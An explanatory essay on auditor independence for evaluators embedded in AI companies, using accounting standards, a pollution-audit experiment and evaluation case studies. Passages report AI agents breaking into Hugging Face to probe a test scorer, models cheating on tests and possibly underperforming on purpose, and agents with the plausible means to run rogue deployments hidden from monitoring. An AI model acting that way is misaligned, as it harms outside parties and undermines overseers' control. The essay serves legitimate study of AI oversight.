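# Auditor independence when evaluators work alongside the firms they assess

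## What auditor independence is and what changes in a joint team

Auditor independence is freedom from ties and pressures that could distort what an examiner finds about a firm or reports to others. The idea comes from financial audit. Shareholders and lenders have no good way of checking the accounts that a company's managers prepare, so an outside accountant examines them and gives an opinion. That opinion is useful only if the accountant would have given an unfavourable one if the accounts had warranted it. The same is true of the judgements of bank supervisors, officials who buy weapons, and organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) models.

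Examiners who share a firm's offices, data and test design learn more than those who keep their distance, but they find it harder to stay independent because the firm has more chances to influence them. AI companies adopted this closer arrangement in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI, two developers of the most capable general AI models, began to admit embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the firm, in principle with access close to an employee's. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Accountants have such standards, and AI evaluators have started to borrow from them. Apollo Research, an evaluator that now has a team at OpenAI, builds on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries for many of the rules in its *Principles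 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### Independence of mind and in appearance

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an international code of ethics for the profession, divides independence into two parts. Auditors have independence of mind when they can reach a conclusion without influences that compromise their professional judgement. They have independence in appearance when they avoid facts and circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that their integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

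Independence of mind and independence in appearance can exist separately. An auditor whose sister runs the client may be scrupulously fair, and an auditor with no visible tie may be too much in awe of the finance director to contradict him. Appearance has a separate rule because people who rely on the report can't inspect the auditor's mind and have little to go on besides visible ties, such as shareholdings. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA called independence crucial to public trust in the results of AI evaluations for much the same reason.

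The words "reasonable and informed" matter, because some critic will object to almost any arrangement. Take two complaints from November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams and choose which staff they speak to. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, pointed to names that recur across the boards of evaluation organisations, to money from the effective altruism movement behind many of them, and to a chief executive who had once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also noticed that their websites look alike. An informed third party would shrug at the websites and take the firm's say over the team seriously. Neither critic identified a finding that an evaluator had softened, so these are complaints about appearance. (So is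 an obvious complaint about one of the critics: Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

A very strict rule about the appearance of independence would also leave almost no qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Accountants faced a similar problem and responded with a method for deciding which ties are acceptable.

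### Naming a threat, judging its size, applying a safeguard

The method is to identify threats, evaluate them, and address any that are too large. A threat is a circumstance that could impair independence, whether or not it has done so. IESBA sorts threats into five categories, illustrated below with everyday examples.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest could sway the judgement. A surveyor earns his fee only if the buyer goes ahead with the house.
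- Self-review: people judge the results of their own earlier work, or a colleague's. A teacher marks an essay that she helped the pupil to write.
- Advocacy: someone has promoted a party's position so far that objectivity suffers. A man who campaigned for a new bypass chairs the inquiry into whether to build it.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the examiner too sympathetic, or too accepting of the other side's work. A driving examiner tests a neighbour's son whom he has known since the boy was four.
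- Intimidation: pressure, real or only perceived, deters the examiner from acting objectively. An estate agent tells a home inspector that she will recommend somebody else if he goes on frightening buyers.

Intimidation can occur without open hostility. One of IESBA's examples is an accountant who feels pressure to agree with a client because the client knows more about the matter. An evaluator visiting an AI company will often be in the same position.

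One situation can also create several threats. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), gives the example of a director who has uncovered emails that need investigating and may raise issues under bribery law. The promise of large bonuses (self-interest), trust in the chief executive (familiarity) and the chief executive's talk of "whatever it takes" (intimidation) could each make the director reluctant to look further.

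Accountants judge a threat by whether it is at an "acceptable level". It is acceptable if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the accountant still complies with the profession's principles. This imagined person need not be an accountant but can understand the work, and considers everything the accountant knows or should know. Accountants assess several small threats together, and they also take surrounding conditions into account. An official complaints system, a regulator with disciplinary powers or an explicit duty to report breaches makes a given tie less worrying. Few such conditions exist for AI evaluators. NPR found that no common rules govern their dealings with AI companies, apart from a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. The same friendship or contract should therefore be treated as a greater threat for an AI evaluator than for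 an accountant.

If the threat is too large, the accountant can remove the circumstance (for example, by selling the shares), apply a safeguard, or decline or end the work. A safeguard, in IESBA's sense, is an action that effectively reduces the threat to an acceptable level, so a good intention or a general policy does not qualify. A reviewer from outside the team might address self-review. Separate teams with separate reporting lines might address self-review, advocacy or familiarity. A second firm that repeats part of the work might address any of the five threats. For some threats no safeguard is enough, and the accountant has to decline or end the work.

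The method has an evident weakness, because the accountant whose independence is under threat is also the one who imagines the third party's view. IESBA lists overconfidence and groupthink among the biases that can distort the exercise and advises accountants to consult other people, but the accountant still makes the first judgement.

### From outside testing to embedded work

Evaluators vary in how independent they are from the firms they assess. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, described a survey in which her team looked at perhaps hundreds of assessments and ranked them by independence, among other things. Developers who assess their own systems are the least independent, and third parties with no contract are the most. Outside teams under contract, with limits on what they may share and when, fall in between. Embedded evaluators generally belong in this middle group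 too, even when a press release describes them as independent.

The most distant arrangement is outside testing of a released product. The evaluator uses the product as any customer would and publishes what it likes. Bogen writes that such evaluators can raise concerns without fear of retaliation but often lack the access to dig deeper. The threats to their independence come largely from their own advocacy and funding. An organisation that lobbies for AI laws has something like an advocacy problem when it tests AI products, and one that depends on donations from people worried about AI has an interest in finding alarming results. Outside evaluators can still receive favours from the firms they assess. According to NPR, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that its unpaid use of AI companies' computing power and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with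 them.

The next arrangement is review of the firm's documents. In March 2026 METR published an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a later Anthropic risk report. Such a reviewer needs the firm's goodwill to see more documents. That adds a self-interest threat, and an intimidation threat if the firm hints that it may not share more. The firm also selects the documents, which is a separate problem from the five threats because even a reviewer with perfect independence of mind can miss whatever the firm leaves out.

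A co-designed test adds the threat of self-review. If the evaluator and developer choose the tasks, methods or pass mark together, an evaluator who later reports that the model passed is also vouching for its own test. The nearest equivalent in accounting is an accountant who installs a client's financial system and then certifies that it works. Joint work on safety methods can create a milder form of the threat. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI assessing the alignment of its models, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. The two organisations had earlier worked together to stress-test OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The threat is smaller than in the accountant's case because trying to break a method is less involved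 than building it, but Apollo may still have to judge models that its advice helped to shape.

Embedded work adds the threat of familiarity and tends to increase the other threats to independence. Evaluators see the same colleagues every day and rely on the firm for passes, equipment and conversation. Reuters reported that the six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware and office space. Self-review also becomes a threat again, because an insider who spots a problem will naturally suggest a fix and may then have to assess it. Goodfire, another of the organisations at OpenAI, will help debug models during training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

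Evaluators described as "embedded" do not necessarily have deep access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access. An evaluator who works inside a firm with little access takes on the familiarity threat without gaining the knowledge that would justify it.

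Evaluators have begun to ask for safeguards, but these cover some of the five threats better than others. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. Its conditions directly address self-interest (no ownership by the companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings) and intimidation (no retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report). The letter has no specific condition for familiarity or self-review, although its general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest could cover both.

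### Detection multiplied by reporting

A count of threats cannot settle whether embedded work is worth the risk, because it leaves out what the evaluator learns. A definition from accounting research brings the two together. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, rank this among the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is looser and leaves room for auditors who improve accounts that broke no rule. DeAngelo's has the advantage that it splits into two factors:

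quality = (chance of detecting a fault) × (chance of reporting it, once detected)

Closer access should raise the first factor. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control over AI. The second factor may fall. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* cites unnamed sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

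Some invented numbers show how the two factors trade off. Suppose an outsider detects 30% of serious faults and reports 95% of those it detects. Its quality is 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%. An embedded evaluator detects 70% but, under more pressure, reports only 60% of those, so its quality is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. To do better than the outsider, the embedded evaluator has to report more than 0.285 / 0.70, or about 41%, of the faults it detects. If narrow access lets it detect only 40% of faults, that threshold rises to about 71%.

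In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 (one in five) have a serious fault, and neither evaluator raises false alarms. A reader sees a clean report on one of these firms.

| Out of 1,000 firms | Outsider | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detected and reported | 57 | 84 |
| Fault detected, not reported | 3 | 56 |
| Fault missed | 140 | 60 |
| No fault | 800 | 800 |
| Clean reports in all | 943 | 916 |
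| Chance of a fault after a clean report | 143 / 943, about 15% | 116 / 916, about 13% |

The chance of a fault was 20% before any evaluation. A clean report from the outsider lowers it to about 15%, and one from the embedded evaluator lowers it to about 13%. The embedded evaluator's clean reports are therefore only slightly more reassuring, even though it exposes nearly 50% more faults. When the outsider wrongly clears a firm, it has almost always missed the fault, whereas the embedded evaluator knew about the fault in 56 of its 116 wrongly clean reports.

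### What the model leaves out

Multiplying the two factors treats them as more separate than they are. Familiarity can lower detection as well as reporting, since an evaluator who has grown too accepting of the firm's work stops looking for faults. The reporting rate also probably varies between faults. A firm has the most reason to press for silence about the most serious ones, so an evaluator that reports 60% of faults overall might report far fewer of those. However, if an embedded evaluator privately tells the firm about a fault and the firm fixes it, the model counts that as a failure even though the danger is gone.

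An evaluator can also publish a report late or leave out revealing details, and the model doesn't account for such partial reporting. The model also depends on a clear definition of a fault, which accounting rules provide but AI safety mostly lacks. NTIA observed that without agreed standards, an AI audit may become a matter of weighing many factors instead of answering a yes-or-no question.

Outsiders cannot observe how often evaluators report the faults they find, because a fault that an evaluator keeps quiet about leaves no public trace. Research on financial audit has the same difficulty. Rajgopal and colleagues collected allegations about deficient audits from US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement releases and from lawsuits against auditors, so they could study only failures that had already come to light.

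That leaves readers to guess, and they may guess too high. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the public learns that an evaluator works inside the firm, correctly believes that it detects 70% of faults, and assumes that it reports all of them. After a clean report, the public will put the chance of a fault at 60 / 860, or about 7%, when the true figure is about 13%. Making the same assumption about the outsider barely changes the estimate, which becomes 14.9% instead of 15.2%. Overestimating an evaluator's candour therefore causes a larger error when the evaluator has better access. DeAngelo's definition concerns quality as the market assesses it, and here the public puts the chance that a fault is detected and reported at 70% when it is actually 42%.

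In the interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, Beth Barnes of METR said she wanted to dispel a similar belief, the sense that "the experts must be on top of this". If customers or lawmakers relax their own precautions because they believe the 7% figure, an embedded evaluator could leave them worse off than the outsider would have, despite finding more than twice as many faults.

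## What evaluators can find out by working inside a firm

Evaluators accept the risks of joint work because much of what they want to know is available only inside the firm. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most AI research happens inside the laboratories, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is moving, and reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. Anthropic has an obvious interest in praising its own openness, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a model requests and read the replies will miss a lot.

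Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that wider access can reduce both false negatives, where an evaluator misses a danger, and false positives, where an evaluator reports a danger that doesn't exist or is smaller than claimed. They use "access" to cover what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluation lasts.

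### What each level of access lets an evaluator check

An outsider with only the public interface can show that a model is able to do something dangerous with one clear demonstration, but showing that it can't is much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that tests of this kind have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The product's safeguards can also hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too few results to support a conclusion. However, outsiders test the product that customers use, so they are less likely to raise a false alarm about something the safeguards would block.

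Evaluators with access to an unreleased model can find dangers before customers do. They learn more if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, evaluators may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to refuse. The helpful-only version prevents the false negative of mistaking a refusal for inability. However, developers may keep changing a model during the evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one customers eventually use.

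Some evaluators can also examine or alter the model's inner workings. They may train it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning) or read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Fine-tuning can uncover dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. Reading the probabilities can reveal rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but the probabilities would show it straight away.

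Reasoning traces are the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of these traces from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, which would have made it look safer than it was. It also detected many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. However, evaluators can't assume that a trace shows a model's actual reasoning. According to Casper and colleagues, the explanations that language models give when asked about their decisions tend not to match the reasoning behind them, and a trace could mislead in the same way.

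Evaluators can use training records to see what a model has had the chance to learn. If test questions also appeared in the training data, a high score may reflect memory and overstate the model's ability. A safety test may instead understate the model's risk, because a developer who knows the test can train the model to behave well on it without fixing the underlying flaw. Training records can help evaluators catch both problems. Charnock and colleagues add that estimates of how much hazardous material got past the developer's filters would help evaluators target their own tests.

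Incident logs record how models have behaved in real use, so evaluators can use them to find misconduct that no one thought to test for. They can also use the logs to correct a false positive, if an alarming action resulted from a broken task. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. The investigators would look for the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and the training and deployment conditions that produced them, which are hard for an outsider to identify from the action alone.

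Staff interviews help evaluators interpret what they have read, but they are unreliable as measurements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. METR, which drew that figure from informal polls and interviews, estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. An evaluator who relied only on the interviews could easily have overestimated the speedup in model progress by a wide margin.

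Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat a test whose result looks wrong.

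### The Frontier Risk Report

METR combined several of these kinds of access in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some autonomy) that the four companies were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read their raw reasoning traces, and gave it non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR also drew on its own tests of public models, published literature and a separate exercise inside Anthropic that had probed the company's defences.

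In the exercise, METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It split the question into means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity depends on the safeguards inside each company, so outsiders would have had the most trouble assessing it. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

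METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but no company had the right to approve the public report. This gave METR more editorial control than some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit its reports for approval.

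The terms still protected the companies in other ways. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have stayed out of the public report, and those with the worst results would have had the most reason to do so.

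METR also admitted that, because it relies on good working relationships with the companies, it contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though an evaluator with no relationship to protect might well have done the same. The silent exit is harder to excuse, because it could have removed a company's entire results without readers knowing.

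METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and now lists a second one, which ran from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, fits those dates. However, it covers only Anthropic, and only how far AI is speeding up the company's own research and development. McCandlish described this work as separate from that of Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

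METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal information. Anthropic supplied data over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the evidence, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

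### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had much less access. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on a set of hacking tasks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that the three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, up from the two originally planned. OpenAI invited them back in early August, after they had asked how it had put the data together, and again in mid-August, when it gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

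METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

The material consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work. To read everything during the six days on site, each investigator would have had to get through about 70 transcripts and 3,900 messages or files a day. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR acknowledged were often unreliable. Greenblatt wrote more bluntly, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that these agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". OpenAI had raised its usage limits so that the team could analyse the data quickly, so the team presumably used the investigated firm's own models for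 at least some of the reading.

METR listed other limits. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, earlier incidents during training, or a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR added that it was aware its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls while drafting, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

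The extra visits made the findings more accurate. The investigators at first thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of some large project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, as planned, the mistake could have gone into the public report.

### Which findings needed inside access

Inside access changed the public account of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Investigators who read the agents' messages and reasoning traces found that around 700 agents had taken part and seemed mainly interested in how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face might have detected the attack from its own systems, but it could not read the agents' messages to each other at OpenAI. The motive matters for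 prevention because guarding the solutions more closely would do little to stop agents who wanted to understand the scorer.

The finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up depended on models that the public had never seen. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from a single jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. METR included internal models and estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, a conclusion it could hardly have reached without the company's figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that readers of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have missed that the company privately thought a doubling plausible.

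More access didn't always bring more certainty. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with less information might have settled on one of the earlier views and been too confident in it.

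Outsiders could have reached other findings on their own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) drew its evidence from evaluations of public models. METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model and inspect its workings. Working inside such a developer would still give evaluators access to training records, incident logs and staff, but little more access to the model itself.

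Even the doubling at Anthropic was partly known already. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier, so thezvi was surprised that METR's team was surprised. METR's access mostly confirmed what people who believed the company had already heard. The confirmation was useful to everyone else because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a commercial reason to appear to be advancing quickly.

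These cases make it plausible that access improves detection, but they don't measure by how much. A fair test would put one team inside a firm and another outside, give them the same question and compare the faults each found. It would also help if neither evaluators nor AI companies ran the comparison, since evaluators want more access and companies want credit for granting it.

### Whether six people can cover a large laboratory

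Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected to the arrangement at Anthropic, telling Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expected six researchers with an employee's access to spend most of their capacity keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. He had seen pairs of auditors find real faults in the parts of a large system that they had time to reach, but he called any assurance about the rest "sampling error".

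How much this matters depends on what the six are looking for. A small team can find common faults by sampling. If 2% of a company's 100,000 records show a certain fault, a team that reads 300 at random has a 99.8% chance of seeing it at least once. If only ten records show it, the chance drops to about 3%. A single grave incident is closer to the rare fault, so sampling would probably miss it. Random sampling also requires a complete list of records, which the evaluators must get from the firm. At OpenAI, the investigators received a comprehensive set of transcripts only on their third visit, after complaining of gaps.

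A team that knows where to look can do much better than one that searches at random, which is a large part of the case for working inside a firm. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, another specialist quoted by Global Security Mag, compared working inside to seeing how a pupil arrived at the answers as well as reviewing the homework. Employees can tell evaluators which project went wrong or which safeguard everybody distrusts. But they can't point out problems they haven't noticed, and they may prefer not to mention some that they have. AI agents can read what the evaluators don't have time for, but the investigators at OpenAI found that such agents often get things wrong.

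Krell still thinks having the six researchers is better than not having them. He wants Anthropic to add more as its models become more capable, and thinks people should meanwhile treat the findings as those of a pilot. A small team can investigate a narrow question properly, as METR did with the speed of Anthropic's research. If the same team reported no problems across the whole company, it would need to list the areas it hadn't examined.

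## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Inside access helps an evaluator find faults, but when the firm chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator can lose work by reporting them. This self-interest threat exists even without a bribe or explicit warning. Several evaluators want the work, and the firm tends to pick one it expects to be lenient. The chosen evaluator knows that a harsh report could lose it next year's contract, and that a reputation for harshness could put off other firms. It therefore has a reason to give every client the benefit of the doubt.

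Some invented numbers make the incentive clearer. Suppose an evaluator expects $500,000 in future profit from a client, and an adverse report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Reporting a fault then costs the evaluator $200,000 on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes it, which would cost it $2 million in lost business, so silence costs only $100,000 on average. An evaluator that cared about nothing but money would report the fault only if

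(chance of exposure) × (loss if exposed) > (added chance of losing the client) × (future profit from the client)

Reformers can change either side of the inequality. If the firm cannot replace the evaluator, the cost of honesty on the right-hand side falls to zero. If someone repeats part of the evaluator's work, raising the chance of exposure to 20%, silence costs an expected $400,000, which is more than honesty costs. A large experiment in India made both changes at once.

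### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state's High Court had introduced a scheme in 1996 that required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

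Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the scheme's formal rules were otherwise strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

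The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system with four changes.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost and leave a modest profit.
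- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both systems.

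Under the old system, auditors fabricated readings on a large scale. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range. A reading just below the limit makes sense to invent because it passes the plant and is still believable. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

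The reformed system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some bunching remained, as auditors at the reformed plants put 39% of their particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with only 14% of the colleges' readings.

Individual audit firms reported differently under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, which let the researchers compare each firm's reports under the two. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the colleges', the estimated effect was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

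The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower than at the other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although these dirty plants had records of breaking the limits and their readings were probably genuine.

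The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants far above it. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Without a regulator ready to act on the reports, the plants would have had little reason to clean up, however truthful the auditors became. Likewise, an AI company will have little reason to change in response to an honest report unless a regulator is ready to act on it.

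### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could pocket a higher fee, or hand some of it back to the plant, if nobody checked their work. Repeat measurements would help less if plants could still shop for an auditor known for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

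The invented numbers illustrate one of these links. Once evaluators are assigned at random, the evaluator no longer fears losing the client, so honesty costs it nothing. The firm could still buy the evaluator's silence with a bribe of a little over $100,000, but repeat measurements raise the required bribe to $400,000.

The evidence for two of the components is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But the bonus started at every reformed plant at once, so another change at the turn of the year could have contributed. At ordinary plants, auditors were more accurate when the colleges had recently visited one of their clients, which suggests that they responded to the risk of being caught. The experiment provides no comparable evidence for random assignment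 or central payment on their own, the parts that supporters of pooled funding for AI evaluators most want to copy.

A second team can measure a chimney ten days later and expect a similar result. In AI evaluation, a second team can likewise rerun a coding test, but a judgement about why a model misbehaved is harder to repeat. Random assignment is also easier when the whole job takes three days a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better where auditors need time to learn a client's books, and embedded evaluators have to learn how a whole laboratory works.

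The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade over time, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### Experts who did not know they were biased

Auditors who invent readings know they are false, but experts who sincerely try to be fair can also favour whoever hired them, even without considering future profit. Courts have long worried about this, because forensic psychologists called by the prosecution tend to judge offenders more dangerous than defence psychologists do. Court records can't show whether being hired causes the difference because, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers deliberately look for experts who are likely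 to support their side.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) studied experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average "prosecution" expert at that gap scored an offender higher than about 80% of the "defence" experts did.

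The bias seems to depend on how much judgement an assessment requires. Palo Alto University notes that it was stronger on a checklist for psychopathy, which calls for clinical inference, than on a more structured instrument that leaves less to the expert's discretion. In AI evaluation, scoring a model on a fixed set of programming problems similarly requires less judgement than assessing whether it acts as its developers intend. Developers are now inviting evaluators inside for the latter kind of work.

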